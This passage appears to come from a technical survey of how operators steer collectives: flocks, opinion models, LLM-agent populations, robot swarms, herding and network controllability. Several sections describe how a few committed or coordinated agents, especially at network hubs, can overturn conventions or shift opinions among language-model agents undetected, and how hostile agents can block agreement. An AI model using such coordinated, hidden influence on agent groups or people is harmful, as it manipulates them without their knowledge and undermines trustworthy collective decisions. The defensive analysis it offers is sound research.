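Han and colleagues asked how much a single added agent could influence a group. They call steering a group without changing its members' rules "soft control", and they call the added agent a "shill". The operator controls the shill, but the other agents treat it as one of themselves. The test case is Vicsek and colleagues' flocking model without its noise, so each agent takes the average direction of those within range.

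Suppose the operator wants every agent to have a heading of 180 degrees, and the agents start with headings from 0 up to 180 degrees. At each step, the shill goes to the agent whose heading is furthest from the target. It takes a heading that is a fixed angle β closer to the target than that agent's, or the target heading itself if the gap is smaller than β.

If β is 90 degrees and ten agents within range of one another all head towards 0, the shill turns them by arctan(1/10), or 5.7 degrees. With 100 agents, the turn is 0.57 degrees. If the shill pointed straight at the target from the start, it would not turn the ten agents at all, because its arrow would cancel one of theirs and the remaining nine would still point towards 0.

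Han and colleagues proved that this method eventually brings every agent as close to the target heading as the operator wants, regardless of how many agents there are or how widely they are scattered. The proof puts no limit on how long this takes. Couzin's informed agents have no such guarantee, but the shill's depends on strong assumptions. The shill must know every agent's position and heading, and be able to appear beside any of them at the next step. A robot bird that had to fly from one part of a flock to another, and could see only the birds nearby, could do neither.

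Adding the wrong number of agents can have the opposite of the intended effect. In *Swarm controlled emergence for ant clustering*, Scheidler and Merkle (2013) simulated ants that gather scattered items into clusters, and added "control agents" whose rules differed slightly from those of the ants. A large number of one type of control agent prevented clustering, but a small number strengthened it. An operator who wanted to break up the clusters and cautiously started with a few of these agents would therefore have strengthened the clustering.

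### Members who never change their minds

Unlike the shill, a committed minority needs no information about the rest of the group. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) calculated how large such a minority has to be in a simple model of opinion. Each agent holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of its opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other. If not, the listener adds it.

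At the start, a committed fraction p of the agents holds A and the rest hold B. When an ordinary agent hears A, it comes to hold both opinions. If it hears A again next, it drops B. With p at 5 per cent, an agent initially has about a 1 in 400 chance of hearing A twice in a row. After the first A, it is far more likely to hear B and return to its old opinion. But agents that hold both opinions sometimes voice A themselves, so each partial conversion makes further ones more likely.

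In a very large group, this feedback brings every agent to A once p passes 9.8 per cent. Just below that value, the group gets stuck with about 65 per cent of all its agents still holding only B.

In a finite group, even a committed minority below the critical share will eventually convert everyone through a long enough run of lucky encounters, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the group. If 100 agents took 1,000 rounds to convert, 200 agents with the same committed share would take roughly a million. Above the critical share, the time grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, so a million agents take about twice as long as a thousand.

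The well-known figure of 10 per cent is specific to this model. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review by Andrea Baronchelli, gives a range of 10 to 40 per cent for versions in which some members are more committed than others. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) used a different model and could not confirm the 10 per cent figure. In that model, a minority had negligible influence during the long periods when strong ties between members kept them in agreement.

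### An experiment with people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on 194 people in 10 online groups. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different one.

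In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of 6 per cent of the other members used the new name at the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members adopted it. One minority that failed had one fewer member than the minority that succeeded in the matching group.

The researchers' model explains why the change is so sharp. In it, people remember roughly their last 12 partners and use the name that was more common among them. Suppose confederates make up 15 per cent of a group and everyone else still uses the old name. The chance that at least 7 of a person's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07 per cent. If confederates make up 25 per cent, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about 20 times as high. Anyone who switches then makes the new name more common in other people's memories.

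In the model of Xie and colleagues, two encounters in a row can convert an agent, whereas in the model of Centola and colleagues it takes a majority of 12 encounters. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 10 and 25 per cent. The Centola model also predicts that a longer memory raises the critical share, though it stays well below half. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to hold everywhere. Their experiment shows only that the tipping point lies between 21 per cent, the largest minority that failed, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded. The participants also had no attachment to the name they gave a face, and people may defend a custom they care about for longer than one they were paid to follow.

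### Conventions among language-model agents

Language-model agents also form conventions, and the size of the minority needed to overturn one varies widely. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had agents play a similar game in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that it belonged to a group. With ten letters to choose from, groups of 24 still settled on a single letter, usually by about the 15th round.

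The test of committed minorities used only two letters, Q and M. Groups starting afresh settled on M more often, so it is called the strong convention. The researchers began each test with the whole group agreed on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
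| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The share of committed agents needed to change a group's choice varies between models and, within one model, with the direction of the change. In a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent could switch the group from Q to M, but switching it from M to Q took six. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q for M without any committed agents. An operator could use ten committed agents to move a Llama 3.1 group from M to Q, but would have to keep them there, because the group would drift back once they left.

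Asking agents for their preferences beforehand would not have revealed this difference, since agents with no history showed no significant preference for either letter. The bias appeared only after a few interactions, because the agents responded differently to equivalent histories. For example, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next with probability 0.85. When the two letters were swapped throughout its history, it chose Q with probability only 0.45.

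Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) removed the second limitation. It used the recorded behaviour of four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to simulate 10,000 agents that could interact only with their contacts on a network.

On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent (300 agents) if they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent (1,600) if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent (3,500) if they had the fewest contacts. These shares differ largely because hubs interact more often. A hub with 55 contacts took part in about 13 interactions per round, and an agent with four contacts took part in about one. For most of the models, groups on networks were also easier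 to overturn than freely mixing ones, so tests in which everyone can meet everyone may make a group look more resistant than it will be in use.

### Shifting opinions in a simulated discussion

In political arguments, unlike in agreeing on a letter, nobody earns points for matching. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated online discussions among 200 language-model agents that played people, with profiles taken from Reddit users. The researchers then added 80 coordinated agents that argued throughout for the position opposed to the initial majority.

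After 50 rounds, 35.2 per cent of the simulated people opposed capitalism, compared with 2.0 per cent in a discussion without the added agents. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5 to 20.0 per cent, and support for Brexit rose by 21.5 percentage points. Opposition to feminism rose by only half a point.

He and colleagues attribute these differences to the strength of the existing consensus, which they consider weak for capitalism and strong for feminism. Their figures do not fit this explanation well. Without the added agents, 89.4 per cent ended up favouring capitalism and 79.5 per cent favouring feminism, so the larger majority was easier to reduce. Some other feature of the topics, or of what the underlying model had learned about them, may matter more.

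The number of added agents mattered too. In the abortion discussion, adding 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and the first signs of an effect appeared with 40. But an agent's reach could matter more than the number of agents. In a separate simulation with 50 people, one added agent whose posts everybody saw, much like a hub on a network, raised the opposition from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent. When half of the people saw its posts, the opposition rose to 23.4 per cent.

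To test whether the shift would last, the researchers withdrew the 80 agents early. Opposition to abortion finished only 1 point higher than in a discussion without the agents when they were withdrawn at round 10, but 5.5 points higher when they were withdrawn at round 30. By round 30, the simulated people were repeating the new arguments to one another, so part of the change could survive without the agents that had started it. How much survived is less clear. He and colleagues describe the result of stopping at round 30 as equivalent to continuing to the end, but 5.5 points is less than half the rise in their main abortion simulation.

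These results don't measure how real people would respond. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes simulating societies with language models as still unreliable, because the agents behave inconsistently and have their own biases. The simulated people were language-model agents, so the results are better evidence about groups of such agents.

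### Attackers, faults and defences

An operator's few members have influence because the others cannot tell them apart from ordinary members, or do not try to. An attacker can exploit this too, so Passaro and colleagues treat the critical share as a measure of how exposed a group is to attack. If an operator can redirect 10,000 agents through 300 hubs, an attacker who gains control of those hubs can also redirect them.

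A faulty member can change a collective without anyone intending it. A robot with broken motors that holds back its swarm is in effect a committed minority of one, because it keeps influencing its neighbours but never responds to them.

Hostile members can stop a group from agreeing without winning it over. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent received a number between 0 and 50, and the group was asked to agree on one of these numbers. A run succeeded if all the honest agents settled on the same number and one of them had started with it. Adding between one and four hostile agents to eight honest ones made success much rarer. The groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad number. But the hostile agents had been told to prevent agreement, so the experiment does not show whether they could have steered the group. The agents also ran on a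 small model, Qwen3-14B, and often failed to agree even without opponents.

One common defence is to make each agent ignore neighbours that differ sharply from the rest. If a shill pointing 90 degrees away joins the ten aligned agents from the earlier example, each agent turns by 5.7 degrees when it follows the average of the 11 headings, but does not turn when it follows the median. Using the median protects the flock from hostile shills and broken robots, but it also makes the operator's own shill useless. Making agents consider more past encounters before they switch has a similar effect, because any minority, whoever controls it, then needs to be a larger share of the group to change the rest.

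Defences can also interfere with the group's ordinary work. In some runs without any hostile agents, Berdoz and colleagues warned the honest agents that there might be some. The warned groups reached valid agreement in 59.1 per cent of runs, compared with 75.4 per cent for groups told that everyone was honest, and took about twice as long.

Detecting and removing the intruders would avoid some of these drawbacks, but He and colleagues expect this to be difficult. Each post can look normal by itself, and the coordination is visible only in how opinion moves across the group. If the intruders have already left, it is too late to remove them, and the change may remain.

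An operator who designed the system can, unlike an outsider, reserve the hubs for trusted agents or have members ignore unusual behaviour unless it comes from an agent with a valid credential. This keeps the operator's influence while shutting out most others, but it concentrates the risk in the hubs and the credential. Halloy and colleagues copied the cockroaches' scent, which was a credential of this kind, using a solvent and filter paper.

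## Changing a collective through its surroundings or through signals to all

An operator can influence a collective without adding members to it. A magnetic field pushes thousands of tiny robots at once, a dog drives a flock of sheep, and a signal to a few members can travel through a network to the rest. With all of these methods, it is fairly easy to move the group as a whole but much harder to make its members do different things.

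### One command for every robot

Very small robots have no room for a computer or much of a battery, so operators often steer them with a field that acts on all of them in the same way. Becker, Demaine and colleagues (2014), in *Particle Computation*, point out that in open space such a field can only shift the entire group, so two robots that start 7 centimetres apart stay that far apart whatever the commands.

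The group's average position is easy to steer, however. Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics*, proved that an operator can control exactly two quantities along each axis, for any number of robots. They chose the swarm's mean position x̄ and mean velocity v̄. Their controller applies the force

u = K_p(x_goal − x̄) − K_d·v̄

The first term pushes the swarm towards the goal and the second slows it down. Suppose the gains K_p and K_d are 4 and 1, and the swarm is approaching at 1 metre per second. When its mean position is 2 metres short of the goal, the force is 4 × 2 − 1 = 7. At 0.2 metres and the same speed, it is 4 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so the swarm slows down. The calculation is no harder for 10,000 robots than for ten.

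Random jostling spreads the robots out, but pushing them against a flat wall can bring them back together. If two robots are 3 and 10 centimetres from a wall and the operator pushes both 8 centimetres towards it, the first stops at the wall and the second ends up 2 centimetres away, so the gap between them shrinks from 7 centimetres to 2. The controller cannot steer the swarm and squeeze it at the same time, so it steers until the spread passes an upper limit, then presses the swarm against a wall until the spread falls below a lower limit.

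Shahrokhi and colleagues steered 100 Kilobots using eight lamps, with the robots heading for whichever lamp was on. The swarm pushed a hexagonal block through a maze in five successful runs, which took 43 minutes on average. All nine runs with rectangular or triangular blocks failed. These blocks jammed in the corners because the controller could push them but not rotate them.

### Using obstacles to place individual robots

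When two robots receive the same command, pushing them against a smooth wall can only reduce the gap between them in the direction of the push, but a rough wall can also increase it. *Algorithms For Shaping a Particle Swarm With a Shared Control Input* (Shahrokhi, Mahadev and Becker, 2016) uses walls rough enough that a robot touching one sticks to it while the others slide past. With two such walls at right angles, an operator can put two robots anywhere in a rectangle. The operator can position any number of robots this way, one at a time, but the total distance they travel grows roughly with the square of their number, and random disturbances spoil the result.

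Becker and colleagues worked with an even cruder command, which sends every robot in one direction until something stops it. They showed that a suitable set of obstacles can rearrange a block of robots into any chosen order in four commands:

1. Up: obstacles stop the columns at different heights, so that every robot has a row to itself.
2. Right: each robot runs into its own obstacle, which stands in a column the designer has picked.
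3. Down: the robots drop into their new rows.
4. Left: the rows close up into a block again.

Rearranging 100 robots this way takes 401 obstacles on a grid about 300 cells wide. Each layout produces only one rearrangement, so whoever designs the layout makes most of the decisions before the operator sends a command.

Obstacles that stand free of the walls are hard to build at a microscopic scale. *Reconfiguration of Externally Controlled Particles in Simple, Constructible Domains* (Fekete, Friemel and colleagues, 2026) presents layouts that have no such obstacles and that an operator could assemble from sticky particles using the same kind of shared command. The layouts sort the robots by destination, one binary digit at a time. Rearranging six robots takes 44 commands instead of four, but the number of sorting rounds grows slowly, from three for six robots to ten for 1,000.

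Choosing freely among all possible orderings takes longer in any layout. A hundred distinguishable robots have about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orderings. With four directions, there are 4ᵐ sequences of m commands, which is fewer than 10¹⁵⁸ even when m is 260. Some orderings therefore need more than 260 commands, wherever the designer places the obstacles. Fekete and colleagues' best layout comes within a constant factor of this kind of limit.

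### Why planning the commands is hard

An operator who cannot design the surroundings, for example inside a patient's blood vessels, has to find commands that work in the surroundings as they are. *Full Tilt* (2019), a paper on this kind of movement, proves that three versions of the problem are *PSPACE-complete*: whether any robot can reach a given place, whether one particular robot can, and whether the group can get from one arrangement to another. PSPACE-complete problems are as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. Fekete and colleagues' work on constructible layouts shows that the first and third versions remain this hard even without free-standing obstacles.

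Becker and colleagues built working logic gates out of sliding balls and obstacles. This suggests why it can be hard to work out where a ball can go, since the answer may depend on the result of a long computation. Many particular cases may still be easy, as with cellular automata.

Sometimes an operator can use an easier plan that ignores where the robots are. *Tilt Automata* (Fekete, Friemel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to gather scattered drug-carrying particles at one spot, assuming that particles merge when they meet. In some layouts this is impossible, even if every place a particle can reach is also reachable from every other. If the particles fill the entire layout, a computer can quickly find a sequence of commands that gathers them or establish that none exists. Such a sequence exists exactly when every possible pair can merge, because the operator can then merge one pair after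 another, wherever the commands have sent the rest.

The same sequence works for particles in unknown positions, since they occupy some subset of the places in a full layout. Deciding whether a particular subset can gather is PSPACE-complete in general, because merging the first pair may move a third particle to a place from which it can never join them. Finding the shortest gathering sequence is also hard, even when the layout starts full.

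### Broadcasting a change of rule

All these robots do nothing except obey the command. Many collectives have interactions of their own, and an operator can sometimes use a broadcast to change those interactions instead of pushing against them. Jang, Ceron and Xiao (2026), in *Per-Agent-Safe Navigation of Globally Driven Robot Collectives via Affine Field Design*, simulated 50 robots that attract one another at long range and repel at short range. If A is the strength of attraction, B the strength of repulsion and J the value of the signal, the robots settle at a spacing of

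(B − J)/(A + J)

With A and B both at 1, raising J from 0 to 0.25 reduces the spacing from 1 to 0.6. The robots then hold this new spacing by themselves, because the signal has moved their set point.

To move the group, the operator makes the signal stronger on one side:

J_i = s₀ + g·(x_i − x̄)

Here s₀ is the same for every robot, g is the slope of the signal, and x_i − x̄ is the robot's position relative to the centre of the group. When J is the same everywhere, the forces between any two robots cancel and the centre stays still. If J is higher at the rear, the rear robots are pulled forwards more strongly than the front robots are pulled backwards, so the whole group advances. On a flat surface the broadcast consists of three numbers whatever the size of the group, whereas commanding 400 robots separately would take 800.

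The group has to stay together for this to work, and in the simulations it began to break up when J reached about half of B. Squeezing and moving both count towards this limit. If J can go no higher than 0.5 and fitting into a corridor takes 0.3, only 0.2 is left for differences between front and rear. Jang and colleagues calculated in advance that the group could pass through corridors no narrower than 1.636 units, and in the simulations it got through at 1.680 but not at 1.670. In corridors slightly too narrow, the robots squeezed in but had too little force left to reach the other end.

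These results come from simulation only, and nobody has verified that a real magnetic field would change the attraction between robots in this way. The controller also needs the position of every robot to calculate its three numbers.

### Herding from outside

A sheepdog influences sheep through its position, because they move away from it. In 2014, Daniel Strömbom and colleagues described a rule by which one dog can move a whole flock. If any sheep has strayed too far from the centre of the flock, the dog goes behind that sheep and pushes it back towards the others. Otherwise, the dog goes behind the flock and drives it towards the destination. The rule works with one dog because the sheep are attracted to one another, so pushing some of them also moves the rest.

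*Emergent Strategies for Shepherding a Flock* (2022) describes three strategies for a single dog, each of which is most efficient for some combination of herd size and dog speed. With several herders, success also depends on how they divide the work. In the simulations in *Herding stochastic autonomous agents via local control rules* (2020), three herders gathered 60 agents in 49 of 50 trials when each searched the entire area for its next target, but in only 13 when each kept to a fixed part of the area. The herders travelled much farther when they searched the entire area.

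Many things that an operator might want to herd, such as bacteria or drops of pollutant, do not flock. Lama and di Bernardo (2023), in *Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems*, simulated targets that wander at random and retreat only from herders close by. Each herder follows a local rule:

- Consider the targets within sensing range, leaving out any that are closer to another herder.
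- Choose the one furthest from the goal.
- Move to a point just behind it, so that it retreats towards the goal.

The herders were slightly faster than the targets, and a trial counted as a success if at least 99 per cent of the targets reached the goal.

When the herders could see everything, the number needed grew with the square root of the number of targets, so four times as many targets needed only twice as many herders. Lama and di Bernardo explain that the targets are spread over an area, while the herders position themselves along its edge, which grows more slowly than the area.

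With a limited sensing range, the square-root rule held only when there were enough targets. Below a critical number, the task took significantly more herders. A herder finds distant targets by moving from one to the next, which works only if each target is within sensing range of another. When targets are sparse, the gaps between them are too wide, and herders miss the outermost ones. The critical number grows with the square of the ratio of the area's radius to the sensing range, so halving the range quadruples it. Removing some of the targets could therefore make the task harder.

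### Planning for the crowd as a whole

Herders that follow local rules do not plan ahead. Planning for every member of a crowd separately runs into the same growth in the number of states as model checking, since 100 agents with ten possible states each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. *A Survey on Large-Population Systems and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) reviews ways to approximate the problem. A mean-field model needs only the share of agents in each state, which here is ten numbers.

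Burger, Pinnau and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling a Self-Organizing System of Individuals Guided by a Few External Agents*, applied the idea to a crowd guided by a few dogs. They replaced the sheep with a density, meaning the share of the crowd at each place and speed, but kept the dogs as individuals. The dogs' movements u should make the following cost as small as possible on average over the journey:

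(σ₁/4)(V − V_goal)² + (σ₂/2)|E − E_goal|² + (σ₃/2M)|u|²

V is the spread of the crowd, E is its centre, and M is the number of dogs. The first term penalises the wrong spread, the second penalises distance from the destination, and the third penalises fast movement by the dogs. The weights of the three terms are σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. Burger and colleagues computed the best movements for larger and larger crowds, and the results approached those calculated from the density. A planner could therefore solve the problem once and use the answer for any sufficiently large crowd.

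The number of dogs in Burger and colleagues' model stays fixed however large the crowd becomes, whereas Lama and di Bernardo needed more herders for more targets. This is because Burger and colleagues assume that every sheep responds to the average push of all the dogs, which does not weaken as sheep are added. Lama and di Bernardo's herders chase one target at a time and affect only those nearby, which seems closer to what a robot clearing up pollution could do. In both models, the herded agents try to avoid the herders but have no destination of their own to return to.

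### Which members of a network need a signal

Some operators can send different signals to different members and let the effects travel through the links between them. Control theorists ask whether this makes the system *controllable*, which means that the inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. For a network with linear responses, the state changes as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x lists the states of the N agents, A gives the strength of each agent's effect on each other agent, u lists the operator's signals, and B specifies which agents receive them. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, present the standard test, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1963. The system is controllable if and only if

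rank [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B] = N

B contains the changes that the signals produce directly, AB those they produce through one link, A²B those through two, and so on. The rank is the number of these changes that are independent, meaning that no combination of the others could reproduce them. An operator needs N independent changes to set N agents separately. Shahrokhi and colleagues established their limit in 2017 by showing that a swarm under one shared command has a rank of 2 along each axis.

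Take a chain of five agents in which each influences only the next, and every link has strength 1. If the operator sends a signal to the first agent, then

- B = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- AB = (0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- A²B = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0)

and the next two steps reach the fourth and fifth agents in the same way. The rank is 5, so one signal is enough.

In another network, a hub influences four followers. With a signal to the hub, B is again (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), but AB is (0, 1, 1, 1, 1) and all later terms are zero, so the rank is only 2. Followers that start out equal stay equal, because the signal reaches them all in the same way. The operator has to send separate signals to the hub and three of the followers, and can then set the fourth follower through the hub. The network therefore needs four *drivers*, or agents with an independent signal.

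In 2011, Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási showed how to find the smallest number of drivers, N_D, from a map of the links:

N_D = max(N − |M*|, 1)

M* is a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two start at the same agent or end at the same agent, and |M*| is the number of links in it. The chain's matching contains all four of its links, so the chain needs 5 − 4 = 1 driver. The hub's four links all start at the same agent, so its matching can contain only one of them, and the hub needs 5 − 1 = 4 drivers.

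The operator does not need to know how strong the links are, since the result holds for almost all possible strengths. According to *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), dense networks with evenly distributed links need few drivers, and these drivers tend not to be hubs.

This is consistent with the experiments on conventions, in which an operator needed far fewer committed agents if they occupied the hubs. A hub only has to push all its contacts towards the same choice to overturn a convention, but making a network controllable requires the operator to be able to give each contact a different value. Liu and Barabási note that the hub's signal still gives full control within the limited set of states where the followers move together, and that would be enough for many operators.

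### One driver may be enough, at a price

The matching result assumes that an agent without input keeps its state forever. In *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012) object that almost nothing real behaves like this. A neuron without input returns to its resting activity, and molecules in a cell break down.

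An agent that returns to a resting state is modelled as having a link to itself. When every agent has one, these self-links form a complete matching, because no two of them start or end at the same agent, so N_D falls to 1 for every network. For example, if the hub and its four followers each return to zero at a different rate, a well-timed signal through the hub can bring the followers to four different values at the same moment, because they respond to it at different speeds.

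However, a single driver in this sense means a single signal, which may have to go to many agents. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) points out that the signal obtained from a matching of self-links is a broadcast, because it goes to every agent in the network. Cowan and colleagues show that the signal only needs to go to a smaller set of agents, from which all the others can be reached by following links.

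The hub can control two followers separately only if they return to zero at different rates. In the theory, equal rates are a coincidence that a tiny change would remove, but manufacturers make the robots in a swarm identical on purpose. Shahrokhi and colleagues observed in 2017 that methods based on small differences between robots apply in theory to any number of them, but that noise cancels the benefit beyond a few tens of robots.

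Reaching a state is also easier than staying in it. Cowan and colleagues point out that an operator needs at least one independent input for each quantity to be held at a chosen value. In the hub example, a steady signal makes each follower settle at a level proportional to the hub's. The proportions depend only on the links and the rates of return, so the operator can take the followers through any combination of values but can hold them only in those proportions.

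The signal may also have to be impossibly strong. Cowan and colleagues therefore think it is more useful to ask whether a system is *almost* uncontrollable than whether it is controllable. In 2014, Fabio Pasqualetti, Sandro Zampieri and Francesco Bullo calculated the energy required, defined as the sum of the squared inputs over time. They proved that in stable networks where any two agents influence each other equally, the energy a fixed number of drivers needs to reach the most difficult states grows exponentially with the size of the network. If the drivers are instead a fixed fraction of the agents, some networks can be controlled with the same amount of energy however large they are.

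A chain of agents shows how the energy needed for control can grow so fast. Suppose each agent passes on half of what it receives. To move the fifth agent by 1 unit, the operator has to move the first by 2⁴ = 16 units, which takes 16² = 256 units of energy. In a chain of 20 agents, moving the last agent by 1 unit means moving the first by 524,288 units, which takes about 275 billion units of energy. Both chains pass Kalman's test with one driver. Adding a second driver halfway along the longer chain would reduce the push needed to move the last agent to 512 or 1,024 units, depending on where the driver is placed.

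### What the theorems leave out

Kalman's test assumes that doubling the input doubles the effect. But an ant with a response threshold of 10 and a steepness of 2 works with probability 0.990 when the stimulus is 100, and doubling the stimulus raises this only to 0.998. Liu and Barabási defend linear models as a first step because such models describe many systems accurately near a steady state. Linear models are less useful for pushing a group past a tipping point, where the group can respond quite differently to a large push than to a small one.

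When responses are nonlinear, a map of the links may not be enough to find the drivers. Suppose an agent switches on only if both its neighbours are on. An operator who controls one neighbour can keep the agent off, but cannot switch it on while the other neighbour is off. If the agent has the same links but switches on when either neighbour is on, the operator can switch it on but cannot be sure of keeping it off. Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, studied networks of such on-off agents, including models of the yeast cell cycle and of flower development. Methods that used only the links sometimes gave too few drivers and sometimes too many, and also picked the wrong ones.

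The operator may not know which links exist, which can be a serious problem, though not knowing their strengths is usually harmless. Links may also change. If the third agent in the five-agent chain loses contact with the fourth, the signal no longer reaches the last two and the operator needs a second driver. *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019) recalculates the number of drivers needed as a network changes. In a flock, the links change whenever the birds change neighbours, so a set of drivers that works now may fail a few seconds later.

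Agents can also change in response to the control itself, whereas the theorems treat A as fixed. Cui and colleagues describe a related difficulty in training many agents at once. Each agent's surroundings keep changing because the others are learning too, and the training may never settle. An operator whose signals teach the agents something faces a similar problem. For example, sheep may get used to a dog that never bites, and the dog would then repel them less the more the operator relied on it.

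Even help can have this effect if thresholds change with practice, as they do in Theraulaz and colleagues' model of ants. Suppose an outsider takes over all the feeding in a colony whose workers have thresholds of 500. The model's forgetting rate is 1, so the thresholds rise to 700 after 200 units of time. When the outsider stops, the larvae have to get 40 per cent hungrier than before to get the same number of workers to feed them, until practice lowers the thresholds again.

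## How much an operator can observe and decide in time

A group can be controllable by Kalman's test and still be more than its operator can handle. The operator has to notice what is happening, choose a response and send it before the situation changes. Theorems give the minimum information this requires, and experiments show how much one person can manage in practice.

### Having enough different responses

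W. Ross Ashby, who built the Homeostat, stated the simplest limit in 1956. His *law of requisite variety* holds that a regulator needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, write it as

H(X) ≥ H(Y)

Here Y is the situation, X is the response, and H is Shannon's measure of information, the average number of bits needed to specify something. For N equally likely possibilities, H is log₂N, so an operator with four commands has at most 2 bits of variety. If a swarm can develop eight equally likely problems, and each needs its own command, handling them all takes 3 bits, and this operator will fail at least half the time.

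An operator with enough commands can still fail by choosing the wrong one. In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, Ashby (1958) related his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise or error a correction channel can remove.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a bacterium copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, moving at random more often or less often. The objection is much weaker if we count only situations that need different responses, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam require. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of a surface that deflects raindrops without a separate response to each. Similarly, if a swarm closes up by itself after losing a robot, its operator has one less situation to respond to.

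### Many small responses or one large one

Counting responses is not enough when a task needs several agents to act together. An army of ants may have far more variety than its surroundings, but it can move a large object only if many ants push the same way. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam therefore measure information separately at each scale. Roughly speaking, C(n) is the information in behaviour that at least n members share. They prove that a system can match its environment only if

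C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) for every n

They also prove a sum rule. If each member's own range of behaviour stays the same, so does the sum of C(n) over all scales. A group can therefore gain variety at large scales only by losing it at small ones.

Take 100 robots that each go left or right with equal probability.

| Arrangement | Information at scale 1 | At scale 10 | At scale 100 | Sum over all scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
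| Every robot chooses alone | 100 bits | 0 | 0 | 100 bits |
| Ten teams of ten, each moving as one | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 | 100 bits |
| All obey one broadcast | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100 bits |

If ten crates each take ten robots to move, and each crate may have to go either way, only the teams have enough variety at the right scale. Robots choosing alone would seldom push together, and a broadcast would send every crate the same way. The theorem can rule out an arrangement, but satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the teams will push their crates in the right directions.

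### What observation adds

An operator also has to find out which response is needed. In Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, control means reducing uncertainty about a system's state, which they measure by its entropy, again in bits. They prove that

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

A controller that does not observe the system can reduce its entropy by at most ΔH_open. With feedback, the reduction ΔH_closed can exceed ΔH_open by at most I(X;C), the information the controller gathers about the system's state. Each bit of observation therefore removes at most one additional bit of uncertainty.

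Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the operator can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly leaves its position just as uncertain, so ΔH_open is zero. An operator who sees the position can always turn the switch off, which removes the whole bit of uncertainty. If the operator's sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, it provides 0.53 bits of information. Following the sensor leaves the switch off with probability 0.9, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the minimum the bound allows.

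Designers can reduce how much an operator needs to observe by providing actions that have the same result from many starting points. For example, an operator who can force a switch off from either position does not need to check it first. Similarly, pressing a swarm against a wall brings the robots together wherever they started. Such actions reduce uncertainty about the swarm's position, but they do not ensure that it is where the operator wants it, since the robots could be pressed against the wrong wall.

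### A thousand agents that drift

An operator has to keep observing if errors grow by themselves. Suppose an agent should stay at zero, but its error doubles at every step. If the operator knows only that the error is between −1 and 1, it will be between −2 and 2 a step later. With one bit of information, the operator can learn which half of that range the error is in, then push the agent one unit towards zero to bring the error back to between −1 and 1. With less than one bit per step on average, the uncertainty would keep growing.

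The *data-rate theorem* extends this to any linear system. A mode is a pattern of errors that grows or shrinks by a factor λ at each step, and it is unstable if |λ| is greater than 1. To stabilise the system, an operator needs a data rate of

R > Σ log₂|λ_i|

where the sum covers only the unstable modes. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits several groups of researchers with versions of the theorem, including Nair and Evans for systems with noise. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, each unstable mode needs its own reliable stream of messages.

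A thousand independent agents with λ = 2 have a thousand unstable modes, so the operator needs more than 1,000 bits per step. Links between the agents can greatly raise or lower this number. In the table, x_i is the error of one agent and x̄ is the average error.

| Group of 1,000 agents | An agent's next error | Unstable modes | Bits needed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting, independent | 2x_i | 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
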